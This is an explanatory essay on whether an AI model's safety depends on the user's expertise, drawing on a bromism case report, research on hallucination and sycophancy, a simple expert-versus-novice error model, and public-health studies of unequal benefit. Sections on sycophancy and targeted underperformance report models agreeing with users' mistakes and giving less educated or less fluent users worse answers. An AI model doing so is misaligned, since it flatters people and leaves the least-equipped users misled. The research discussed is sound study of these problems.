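# Does the Safety of an AI Assistant Depend on the Expertise of Its User?

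## What it means for safety to depend on the user

An AI assistant is a chatbot or agent that a company builds on a large language model, a program that generates text. People use assistants for advice or work, asking about symptoms, contracts, debts and computer code. Some of the answers are wrong, and in a private conversation usually only the user can notice. An assistant may therefore be safer for a user who knows the subject than for one who does not, even when both receive the same answer.

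The question concerns ordinary users who want help. The International AI Safety Report 2026 separates malicious use of AI from malfunctions, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. Malicious use needs separate treatment because knowledge of the subject may make an assistant more dangerous when the user is planning an attack. Malfunctions include false information, flawed code and misleading medical advice. The report warns that such failures can cause physical or psychological harm when users leave them unchecked, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

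### One answer, two readers

The case report *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He recovered over a three-week stay.

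His doctors then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride. The reply also included bromide, with a note that context matters but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The doctors saw the problem at once, since a medical expert would be unlikely to mention sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute. The answer did them no harm, and they published it as a caution to colleagues.

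The comparison is loose. The man's chat log is unavailable, he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0 (both long superseded), and the doctors already knew the outcome. Still, it shows that the man himself was the last check. When Live Science contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's service terms, which tell users not to rely on the output as a sole source and so leave the checking to them.

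### Why a well-behaved assistant still makes mistakes

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers train a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from curated examples of instructions paired with good responses. Developers then train it on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind raters prefer. Developers often train a second model to predict the ratings and use it in place of the raters.

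Developers aim for aligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that follows their intended standards of helpfulness, honesty and harm avoidance. An assistant can meet those standards and still be wrong. A residual error is a mistake that remains in its answers after training and built-in safeguards, and that only the user is left to catch.

Some residual errors are plain falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining would produce falsehoods even if every training text were true. They prove that a model's rate of generating false statements is at least roughly twice its rate of mistakes in sorting valid statements from plausible false ones. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, this sorting is guesswork. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least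 a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which can also teach models to guess. A confident tone therefore gives the user little evidence that an answer is correct.

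Missing context causes a different kind of error, in which every sentence can be true. For example, bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, but that statement became dangerous when someone thinking about food read it.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is mistaken. Researchers have usually blamed training on human ratings, on the theory that people reward answers that flatter them. Two papers from autumn 2026 weaken that account. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models, using three tests. Before training on ratings, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards, and that training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the ratings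 themselves. In one large set from crowdworkers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. In another set, with raters from five countries, it almost disappeared.

Ratings probably contribute something, though less than is usually claimed, and commercial developers with private training data may see a different pattern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a clearer effect at the time of use. When they placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, agreement with the user rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models in cases that called for correction. An assistant that keeps notes on its users may be more likely to go along with their mistakes.

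### Unequal risk and unequal answers

The claim that safety depends on the user can mean that the same answer is riskier for some users than for others, or that some users get worse answers. People often confuse these two claims. Both can be true, but they need different evidence.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same answer is less safe for some users than for others. The researchers collected replies to health and money questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model then scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, once without information about the user and once with a user profile. Without a profile, the replies scored about 5, or "safe". The same replies scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe", with the profile of a highly vulnerable person, and 5 or 6 with that of a person of low vulnerability. The researchers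 did not validate these scores against human experts, so the exact size of the drop means little. They also counted debt, isolation and chronic illness as vulnerability, along with limited technical literacy. The experiment therefore supports the view that a user's circumstances change the risk of a given answer, but it doesn't show how much of that risk comes from lack of knowledge.

Evidence that models answer some users less well than others comes from experiments that vary the prompt. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies before multiple-choice questions. They tested three models, all now old, and each was less accurate on a test of common misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 open models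 the same writing requests in more and less fluent English. The less fluent requests got lower-quality replies, but the effect was modest. One step up a four-point scale for a single aspect of fluency added between 0.04 and 0.14 points on a five-point quality scale.

Answers can also be unequal when the model has no information about the user. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), eight models answered questions in English and were about 30 percentage points less accurate on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the United Kingdom or the United States. A Nigerian asking about local matters will therefore get more wrong answers than a Londoner doing the same, because of the topic.

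Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a topic probably reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so training on their ratings could make models less accurate for users who also know little about it. They did not test this, and the later findings on sycophancy give some reason to doubt that ratings have so large an effect.

The remedies differ too, because a developer can in principle fix unequal answers by changing the model, but unequal risk would remain. Even an assistant that treated everyone the same would make mistakes, and some users would be better at catching them. If such an assistant helped everyone but helped knowledgeable people more, the gap between them and other users would grow, an effect that public health researchers call intervention-generated inequality. Reducing that gap might even require giving different people different answers.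 For example, the question the doctors expected, about why someone wants to replace chloride, protects a novice but wastes a chemist's time.

### Where the user's knowledge matters

Knowledge can help before the answer arrives, while the user reads it, and after the user has acted on it.

**Describing the problem.** A dietitian would have made clear that the substitute was for food, but nobody knows whether the man did. Kempermann and colleagues studied this stage by adding one, three or five facts about the user to each question. For the most vulnerable profiles, the safety score rose from 3 to almost 4, but scores with and without the full profile still differed by about a point. It made no significant difference whether the facts came from professionals' ranking or from ordinary users' ranking of what they would be likely to mention. For health questions, the two groups' top-five lists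 shared 4.5 items on average.

That is mildly encouraging about laypeople, but what people say they would disclose may differ from what they type. The participants also ranked 14 standard items, such as income and debt, which is easier than knowing that a particular symptom matters. An Oxford medical trial, discussed later, had members of the public describe cases to an assistant in their own words.

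**Judging the answer.** Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, a commentary that credits several AI tools as co-authors, separates two difficulties. A user may not know what a good answer looks like, or may not realise that anything has gone wrong and so have no reason to check. A Guardian investigation of Google's AI search summaries, covered by Search Engine Journal in January 2026, included an example of both. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. This sounds like ordinary healthy eating to most readers, but a director at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called it completely incorrect and potentially dangerous. Google disputes the reporting and says many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots.

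Sycophancy is hard to see for the same reason. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices debugged machine-learning programs with an assistant. Those given a highly sycophantic version relied on it too much and did poorly, and most participants did not notice the sycophancy.

A user who lacks expertise may need an assistant to correct a false belief that an expert would already recognize as false, and can miss a correction that is unclear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on requests that contained a false statement, such as a student asking for study resources about a supposed fact. About 65% of the replies contained some correction, but 29% of all replies mixed correction with affirmation, and these tended to begin with the affirmation. The paper also reports that, among 300 people shown replies, ambiguous corrections could leave the misconception in place.

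**Recovering from a mistake.** The man with bromism had noticed acne, fatigue, insomnia and unusual thirst, which his doctors recognised as further signs of bromide poisoning once they suspected it. Knowledge of that kind can help a user stop a mistake sooner. A second opinion can too, but it takes money and time. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health* reports that in a March 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), one in five of those who used AI for health gave cost or access to care as a major reason, and the share was larger among people with low incomes. Some of the people who most need a professional to check the assistant's advice are therefore using the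 assistant because they cannot get professional care.

### What counts as expertise

"Expertise" covers several things, and a user may have one without the others. Domain expertise is knowledge of the question's subject, such as medicine or law. AI literacy is knowing how assistants work, where they fail and how to question them. A user also needs the motivation to check the assistant's answers, and resources such as time, money and access to someone who can help.

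Knowing a subject and knowing how language models fail are separate kinds of expertise, and a user may have only one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) cites a court brief containing six nonexistent cases, all generated by a language model. The lawyers who filed it were trained to look up cases, but they may not have known that a model can invent one, or may not have taken the time to check. The paper also cites research on "need for cognition", a person's inclination to think things through, which found that people with less of it are more likely to accept wrong output. A programmer may have the opposite problem from the lawyers, knowing exactly how language models fail but being unable to tell whether a drug dose is right.

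Researchers often record formal education because it is easy to ask about, but it is only a rough stand-in for any of these. A tax lawyer, for example, is highly educated but a novice in medicine. The man who ate bromide had studied nutrition in college, and according to the case report, this inspired his experiment. His limited knowledge of nutrition may have given him the confidence to try it.

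Surveys can mislead in a similar way. KFF (2026) found that US adults with a college degree, and those with household incomes of $90,000 or more, were more likely than others to feel confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true. The poll did not test whether they could. People with more education also tend to have higher incomes, so a graduate who avoids harm may have done so by spotting the error or by paying for a doctor. Health literacy, the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information, is closer to the skill in question, but it covers only health.

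### Relying too much and too little

Overreliance means accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its answer when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behavior, while trust is a feeling. Someone who doubts an assistant may still follow its advice to save time.

Researchers call a user's reliance appropriate when the user can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference, a definition that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts. A user can get good results without meeting this definition. If an assistant is right 95 times in 100, a user who accepts every answer will be right 95 times without having judged any of them, and will accept all five errors. An expert who catches those five errors but also rejects ten correct answers could do worse than that user, depending on what the expert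 does instead.

Expertise may therefore reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. Researchers have paid less attention to underreliance, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that it can do as much harm. Someone who dismisses an assistant's correct warning to seek urgent care may have no other source of advice if they have no doctor to ask.

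## A simple model of who catches an assistant's mistakes

Experts catch some of an assistant's errors but also reject some of its good answers. Whether the benefit outweighs the loss depends partly on how often the assistant is right, and a short formula gives the break-even point.

### Two ways to end up wrong

Suppose that a share *a* of the assistant's answers are right, and that the user catches and corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones. Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the total and the user misses 1 − *d* of them, so a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) of all answers are errors that get past the user. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use the same expression for workers who review an AI's output.

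A user can also spoil a right answer. Let *c* be the chance that the user accepts a right answer, and *u* the chance that the user is still right after rejecting one, for example because they look the question up and come back to the same answer. This adds a second term:

Final error rate = (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) + *a*(1 − *c*)(1 − *u*)

To correct an assistant's error, the user has to notice it and then get the answer right without the assistant. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) treats these two steps separately. A patient who rightly doubts a diagnosis, for instance, still doesn't have a correct one. Someone who notices 80% of wrong answers but can replace only half of those with a right one has a *d* of 0.4. With yes-or-no questions, noticing an error is enough to correct it, but *u* is zero, because anyone who rejects a correct "yes" is left with "no".

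*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) describes a person who is right 60% of the time alone and has a computer aid that is right 70% of the time. The paper dates from the late 1980s but appeared online much later. In its example, the person accepts half of the advice, at random, and after rejecting advice has less time left and is right only 40% of the time. The pair is then right 55% of the time, which is worse than either alone. If the person instead accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, the pair is right 66% of the time, still below the 70% they would get by accepting everything. Checking advice can therefore lower accuracy even when the person has some ability to spot errors.

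### An expert and a novice

The numbers in this example are invented. The expert catches and corrects 70% of wrong answers (*d* = 0.7), accepts 85% of right ones (*c* = 0.85), and reaches a right answer half the time after rejecting a right one (*u* = 0.5). The novice catches and corrects only 20% of wrong answers (*d* = 0.2), accepts 97% of right ones (*c* = 0.97), and reaches a right answer only 20% of the time after rejecting a right one (*u* = 0.2).

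| Assistant's accuracy | User | Uncaught assistant errors | Right answers the user spoils | All final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Expert | 6.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| 80% | Novice | 16.0% | 1.9% | 17.9% |
| 98% | Expert | 0.6% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| 98% | Novice | 1.6% | 2.4% | 4.0% |

The expert makes fewer errors overall than the novice with the weaker assistant, but about twice as many with the better one, nearly all from rejecting correct answers. The two users do equally well when the assistant is right about 91% of the time. When it is right 98% of the time, someone who accepted every answer would have an error rate of 2%, lower than either user's.

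The crossover depends on assuming that the expert rejects five times as many right answers as the novice. If the expert accepted 97% of right answers, as the novice does, their error rate with the better assistant would be 2.1%, and they would do better than the novice at every level of accuracy. The crossover also disappears if the expert is right at least 84% of the time after rejecting a right answer. That seems plausible for a specialist with time to look things up, but less so for one who answers from memory.

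There is some evidence that people who resist bad advice also resist good advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed a study of non-experts' judgments about art. Participants whose performance held up better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

A field experiment found something like the crossover. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to pick out job applicants with strong mathematical ability, and gave some of them recommendations from an algorithm. One version was right about 85% of the time, another about 75%, and the recruiters knew which they had. With the better AI, experienced recruiters were less accurate than inexperienced ones. Dell'Acqua suggests that experienced recruiters were more likely to think for themselves, which made them more accurate when the AI was weak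 but less accurate when it was perfect. However, experienced recruiters are not necessarily better at judging mathematical ability, and the AI was a scoring algorithm rather than a chatbot.

### Why the two measures can disagree

The novice in the example misses 80% of the assistant's errors and the expert misses 30%, so the novice misses 2.67 times as many, however good the assistant is. But the absolute gap shrinks as the assistant improves. With the weaker assistant, the novice is left with 10 more uncaught errors per 100 questions than the expert, and with the better one, only one more. A company could accurately report that it had cut the gap by 90%, and a critic would still be right to reply that novices missed 2.67 times as many errors as experts.

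Total error can show the opposite pattern because it also includes correct answers that users wrongly reject. As the assistant improves, the expert has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to reject.

People who behave very differently can also have the same total error. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) considers yes-or-no decisions made with an AI that is right 70% of the time. A person who accepts every answer will be right 70% of the time, with no protection against the AI's mistakes. A person who accepts only 40 answers in 100, rejecting all 30 wrong answers and 30 right ones, will also be right 70% of the time, despite being fully protected against the AI's mistakes.

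In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photos with an assessment of the specifications. When the screen showed that the two assessments agreed, people accepted the AI's advice more often, both when it was right (so *c* went up) and when it was wrong (so *d* went down). When researchers test a new feature that has this effect, average accuracy can rise because most of the AI's advice is right, even though people catch fewer of its mistakes.

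Which measure matters more depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An expert who wrongly rejects a drug dose may lose ten minutes looking it up, while a novice who accepts a wrong one may end up in hospital. In the example with the better assistant, the expert is safer than the novice if rejecting a right answer does, on average, less than a fifth as much harm as accepting a wrong one. But some mistaken rejections are very harmful too.

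### From errors to harm

An error rate leaves out how often people use the assistant and what a mistake does to them. For the assistant's own errors, a simple estimate is:

Expected harm = number of uses × chance of an uncaught error × cost of that error to the user

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice with $100 in savings and an expert with none each ask the better assistant 50 money questions a year. Each uncaught error leads to an unexpected $100 bill. The novice pays it from savings, but the expert has to miss a rent payment, and late fees bring the total cost to $400. The novice can expect to lose $80 a year (50 × 1.6% × $100) and the expert $120 (50 × 0.6% × $400), even though the expert catches far more errors.

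In this example, expertise cuts uncaught errors by a factor of 2.67, so an expert still expects more harm than a novice if each uncaught error harms the expert more than 2.67 times as much. Savings, a doctor who can see you tomorrow, or a friend who knows the law can limit the harm an error does. This effect of circumstances fits the lower safety scores that Kempermann and colleagues found for vulnerable users.

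More frequent use can cancel out improvements in accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI to prepare them. Even if better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half. Similarly, if the assistant's accuracy improves from 80% to 98%, the novice's rate of uncaught errors falls to a tenth, but if the novice then asks ten times as many questions, the number of uncaught errors stays the same. The extra questions may still be worth asking, because most of the answers will help.

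### What the model leaves out

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but people check less when they expect fewer errors. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and were less accurate on average than those with the worse one. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows mathematically how this can happen. In its model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time between projects and chooses how long to check each one. A better AI leads to more successful projects if the worker judges its ability correctly, but a worker who overrates it can cut back on checking so much that fewer projects succeed. A failed project in this model earns nothing but does no damage. When failure means a wrong drug dose, checking less could cause harm even if the worker judges the AI correctly.

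Yin and colleagues study the same problem for an employer who pays for correct results. The minimum payment that keeps a worker checking roughly doubles each time the AI's error rate halves. They propose planting known errors among the tasks and paying a bonus for catching them, but nobody does this for a person asking about symptoms at home. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of related research, adds that checking takes less effort when people can tell which tasks the AI is likely to get wrong. AI literacy might therefore help users decide when to check, even if they know little about the subject.

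Vigilance may also fall faster for some users than for others. Huang and colleagues find that small differences in checking ability can lead to very different behaviour, because people check only when it seems worth the effort. With their illustrative functions, if one person stops checking once errors fall to 1 answer in 100, an otherwise identical person who is half as good at checking stops at 2 in 100. If the novice in the example stopped checking the better assistant while the expert continued, the novice would miss 3.3 times as many errors as the expert, rather than 2.67 times as many.

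Experts could also get worse at catching mistakes. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models skills that fade without practice, and a more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from. By its estimate, a radiology department would need its doctors to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from a machine to preserve their ability to read scans unaided.

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), however, said that how much they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Checking more when the stakes are high should protect them where errors would do the most harm, provided that they recognise the stakes. Some also described prompting the assistant repeatedly without thinking about the content of its answers, so a long conversation doesn't prove that the user checked carefully.

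Expecting errors is a first step toward catching them. In a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 2% of respondents said generative AI never makes mistakes and another 18% said it rarely does. Respondents very familiar with the technology had 2.64 times the odds of saying it often makes mistakes, compared with those unfamiliar with it.

**Errors that fool experts.** In the example, the expert is equally likely to catch any error, but some errors are much harder to see. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) finds that fluent wording and citations can mask factual mistakes. If developers remove the obvious errors first, the remaining ones may be errors that experts also miss, which would shrink the expert's advantage.

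An expert may also share the assistant's mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models how much of the AI's information the human already has. Suppose a doctor and an assistant both rely on the same outdated guideline. The doctor may take the assistant's agreement as independent confirmation and so count the same evidence twice. In the model, this double counting can make a person's decisions worse than if they had never seen the AI's advice. The doctor's knowledge doesn't protect against this error, though someone with less training might do no better.

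The example also assumes that experts and novices get right answers equally often. They may not, because they ask about different things, and *NaijaFacts* found that accuracy varies by topic. Specialists who use the assistant only for hard cases may get more wrong answers than novices do. If the assistant were right on 80% of the expert's questions and 98% of the novice's, 6% of the answers the expert received would be uncaught errors, compared with 1.6% for the novice.

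## What public health research shows about who benefits

The previous section used invented numbers for the expert and the novice, but public health researchers have collected real data on a similar problem. They study whether people who struggle with health information end up in worse health, and who benefits most when a government or clinic offers everyone the same help. Although little of this research involves AI, it gives some idea of what to expect when a company offers everyone the same assistant.

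### Health literacy and health

*Low Health Literacy and Health Outcomes* (Berkman, Sheridan and colleagues, 2011) divides health literacy, or skill with health information, into reading, working with numbers (such as those on a food label or blood sugar meter), and speaking and listening. The paper estimates that about 80 million US adults have limited health literacy, with higher rates among people who are elderly, poor, from ethnic minorities or without a high school education.

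Berkman and colleagues reviewed 96 studies that tested people's skills directly instead of asking people to rate themselves. People with low scores went to hospital and emergency departments more often, were less likely to get a flu vaccine or a mammogram, and were worse at taking medicines correctly and understanding labels. The reviewers rate this evidence as moderate and give their top rating to only one finding, that elderly people with low health literacy have higher death rates. In two large US groups, their death rate was 1.27 to 1.75 times that of people with adequate health literacy, depending on the group and what the researchers adjusted for. Studies of sticking to treatment and of control of diabetes and blood pressure conflicted too much to support a conclusion.

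Later reviews mostly reach the same conclusion. *Association between health literacy and mortality* (Fan, Yang and Zhang, 2021) pooled 19 studies that followed 41,149 people, mainly older adults and people with heart failure. Those with low health literacy had a 25% higher risk of death, though the results varied a lot between studies. *Health Literacy in Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (2025), a review of 70 studies, reports that 17% to 47.5% of participants had low health literacy, depending on the study, and that these patients tended to manage their condition less well.

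It is harder to say whether low health literacy causes the harm. All the studies in Berkman and colleagues' review were observational, and people with low health literacy also tend to be poorer and less educated. One study that Fan and colleagues pooled, of 795 older people in the UK, adjusted for IQ at age 11, current reasoning ability, education, occupation and health. It found no link between health literacy and death. Health literacy tests may therefore partly measure general ability. But Berkman and colleagues warn that adjusting for too many related factors can hide part of a real effect.

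The tests also don't measure whether people can spot a false statement, the skill that matters most for catching an assistant's mistakes. Fan and colleagues describe the common tests. In one, people fill in missing words in medical passages and answer questions about numbers. In another, they read aloud 66 medical words, from "fat" to "impetigo", and in a third they say how confident they are with medical forms. Someone could get full marks and still believe the Google summary about pancreatic cancer, which was easy to understand.

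### How a helpful measure can widen a gap

In 1971 Julian Tudor Hart, a British doctor, proposed an "inverse care law", which holds that the people who most need medical care are the least likely to get it. Others later proposed an equivalent "inverse prevention law" for measures that prevent illness. *What types of interventions generate inequalities?* (Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues, 2013) looks for evidence that such measures create inequality between better-off and worse-off people.

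They count a measure as generating inequality only if it creates or widens a gap, so researchers need to know who was worse off at the start. In the UK, for example, several ethnic minorities smoke less than white people do. A programme that helped more white smokers to quit would have unequal effects, but it would not give those minorities a new disadvantage in smoking rates.

As with the expert and the novice, whether a gap has widened can depend on how researchers measure it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a city opens a free medicines helpline. Before then, 100 in every 1,000 well-informed residents make a serious dosing mistake each year, as do 200 in every 1,000 poorly informed residents. A year after it opens, the figures are 40 and 120.

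| | Well informed | Poorly informed | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per 1,000 before | 100 | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Mistakes per 1,000 after | 40 | 120 | 80 | 3.0 |

Both groups are better off, and the absolute gap between their mistake rates has shrunk by a fifth. But poorly informed residents used to be twice as likely as well-informed ones to make a mistake, and are now three times as likely. The ratio rose because the helpline prevents 60% of mistakes among well-informed residents and only 40% among poorly informed ones. In the previous section, the ratio stayed the same because a more accurate assistant cut both users' uncaught errors by the same proportion.

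The ratio between the two groups shrinks instead of growing if the city counts people who avoid a mistake. Well-informed residents were 1.13 times as likely to avoid one for the year before the helpline (900 against 800) and 1.09 times as likely afterwards (960 against 880). The absolute numbers seem more useful for deciding whether to keep the helpline, since it spares 80 in every 1,000 poorly informed people a mistake, and 60 in every 1,000 well-informed ones. The growing ratio of mistakes is still a good reason to ask why the helpline works less well for the people who need it more.

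### Where gaps open

Veinot, Mitchell and Ancker (2018), in *Good intentions are not enough*, find that gaps can open at four stages with digital health tools. Better-off people may have easier access to a tool, use it more, keep to it better, or get more benefit from the same use.

Access is probably less of a problem for AI assistants than for many health services. *Solidarity or Segregation?* (Barnhart, 2026) discusses ChatGPT Health, a feature OpenAI launched in January 2026 that can draw on a user's medical records. Anyone offered it needs only a smartphone and an internet connection, although at launch the link to medical records seemed to work only in the United States.

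Unequal uptake is common in earlier health programmes. *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries* (Hayre, Canning and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of courses that teach people to manage a long-term illness. People with low incomes were less likely to enrol and less likely to finish, though courses designed for them did improve their health. AI assistants may not follow this pattern, because KFF's poll suggests that the cost of care leads some people with low incomes to use them.

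Veinot's *Health Informatics and Health Equity* lists studies in which less educated people were less likely to stick with online programmes for quitting smoking, drinking less, losing weight or treating mental illness. Asking an assistant a single question doesn't take that kind of persistence, but acting on the answer for months may.

Some groups can benefit more than others even when use is equal. Veinot also describes a project in 198 US primary care practices that gave doctors feedback on how their patients were doing. Blood pressure control improved more for patients who were white, non-Hispanic or better off, although the project had no control group. The patients did not have to use the tool, so their skill with it cannot explain the difference. For an AI assistant, catching residual errors is part of this stage, where use leads to benefit.

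### How much effort a measure asks for

Adams, Mytton and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable* that a measure is more likely to widen gaps if people need a lot of "agency" to benefit from it. Agency here means personal resources, including understanding, psychological strength, time and money. Better-off people tend to have more of each.

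The main example is folic acid, a vitamin that reduces the risk of some birth defects if women take it around the time of conception. If a health service prints a leaflet recommending supplements, a woman has to see the leaflet, read it, understand it, buy the supplements and take them. If a fifth of the remaining women drop out at each step, 33 in 100 end up taking folic acid. If millers add it to all flour instead, a woman only has to keep eating bread, and the same dropout rate leaves 80 in 100.

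Small differences at each step also compound, a point that Adams and colleagues take from a 2009 chapter by White, Adams and Heywood. Suppose a tenth of better-off women and a fifth of other women drop out at each step. The leaflet then works for 59 in 100 better-off women and 33 in 100 others, a gap of 26. Fortified flour works for 90 and 80, a gap of 10.

Financial incentives can be less effective when people have to make an effort to get them. *The impact of the consumer and neighbourhood food environment on dietary intake*, a systematic review, finds that discounts at the point of purchase tend to improve diets more than labels or cash-back offers that shoppers have to claim.

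The evidence on inequality itself is more mixed. Lorenc and colleagues drew on 12 systematic reviews, and *The effects of public health policies on health inequalities in high-income countries* (Thomson, Hillier-Brown and colleagues, 2018) drew on 29. The table compares measures that require more of people with measures that require less.

| Measure | What people must do to benefit | Reported effect on the gap |
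|---|---|---|
| National folic acid campaign in the Netherlands | Notice the advice, buy supplements, take them | Widened, but stayed about the same where a local campaign also targeted poorer women (Thomson and colleagues) |
| Mandatory folic acid in food | Eat the food | Narrowed in two studies, mostly widened in three (Thomson and colleagues) |
| Media campaigns against smoking | Notice the campaign, then quit | Widened (Lorenc and colleagues); inconclusive (Thomson and colleagues) |
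| Higher tobacco prices | Smoke less or quit | Narrowed by income and occupation but widened by education (Lorenc and colleagues); little difference in the better studies (Thomson and colleagues) |
| Taxes on unhealthy food and drink | Buy less of the taxed products | Narrowed for diet but not for weight (Thomson and colleagues) |
| Water fluoridation | Drink tap water | Children's teeth improved in richer and poorer areas, but the studies were too weak to settle the effect (Thomson and colleagues) |
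| Workplace smoking bans | Very little | Widened (Lorenc and colleagues; also the better studies in Thomson and colleagues) |

The Dutch campaign fits the argument best. France has also relied on advice, and *Social Inequalities in Prenatal Folic Acid Supplementation* reports that only 26% of pregnant women there took folic acid around conception. Women who were young, poor, less educated or single parents were less likely to take it, even when the researchers left out unplanned pregnancies.

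The case for fortified food is weaker than Adams and colleagues suggest. They cite a review as showing that campaigns worsen inequalities more than fortification does, but Thomson and colleagues say the same review found only some support for this, from studies that measured different things in different countries. *Periconceptional bread intakes indicate New Zealand's proposed mandatory folic acid fortification program* estimates that adding folic acid to bread would help the least advantaged women most, but the estimate is based on how much bread 677 women said they ate, and the study did not measure anyone's health.

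Smoking bans are the clearest counterexample, since a non-smoker in a smoke-free office benefits without doing anything. Low-emission zones, which restrict polluting vehicles, are another. In the one study that Thomson and colleagues found, they improved the air for everyone but helped the wealthiest residents most. A measure that takes no effort still helps only the people it reaches, and those may be people who work in offices or live in the part of the city it covers.

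Information can also narrow gaps. Thomson and colleagues cite one study in which the UK's "5 a day" campaign for fruit and vegetables did so. Hayre and colleagues describe research in which Nutri-Score, a simple grade on the front of food packets, improved choices most among disadvantaged shoppers. More complicated labels sometimes led low-income men to choose worse food. The same information can therefore help or hurt the same people, depending on how hard it is to use.

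The most recent review, by Hayre and colleagues, covers 35 systematic reviews, only three of which they rated as high quality. They conclude that measures requiring little effort narrow gaps most consistently, and that only measures requiring a lot of effort widened them. But most reviews of high-effort measures found no widening. The claim that low-effort measures never widened gaps also looks too strong, because one study they describe found that smoking bans protected only children from households with higher-skilled jobs. High effort is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not reliably predict which measures will widen a gap.

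When a measure requires little of the public, somebody else usually has to do more. *Development and application of the Demands for Population Health Interventions (Depth) framework* therefore counts the demands on organisations as well as on individuals. Flour fortification, for instance, moves the work from pregnant women to millers. Governments often prefer to leave the work to the public. *Is Obesity Policy in England Fit for Purpose?* classified 312 English policies from 1992 to 2020 and found that 43% depended heavily on individual effort, while 19% changed people's surroundings. Nearly two-thirds of those 19% were voluntary, such as requests that food companies change their recipes, and voluntary schemes tend to miss their targets.

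Low-effort measures also need upkeep. New Zealand planned its bread fortification around women who ate three or four slices a day, but by the time of the survey they ate about two. The planned dose would have given them 119 extra micrograms of folic acid a day instead of the intended 140.

### How far the comparison with AI assistants holds

Checking an assistant's answer, like acting on a health leaflet, takes understanding, time, and sometimes money for a second opinion. This is a reason to expect people with more of these resources to catch more of an assistant's errors, but the public health studies did not test whether anyone could catch errors.

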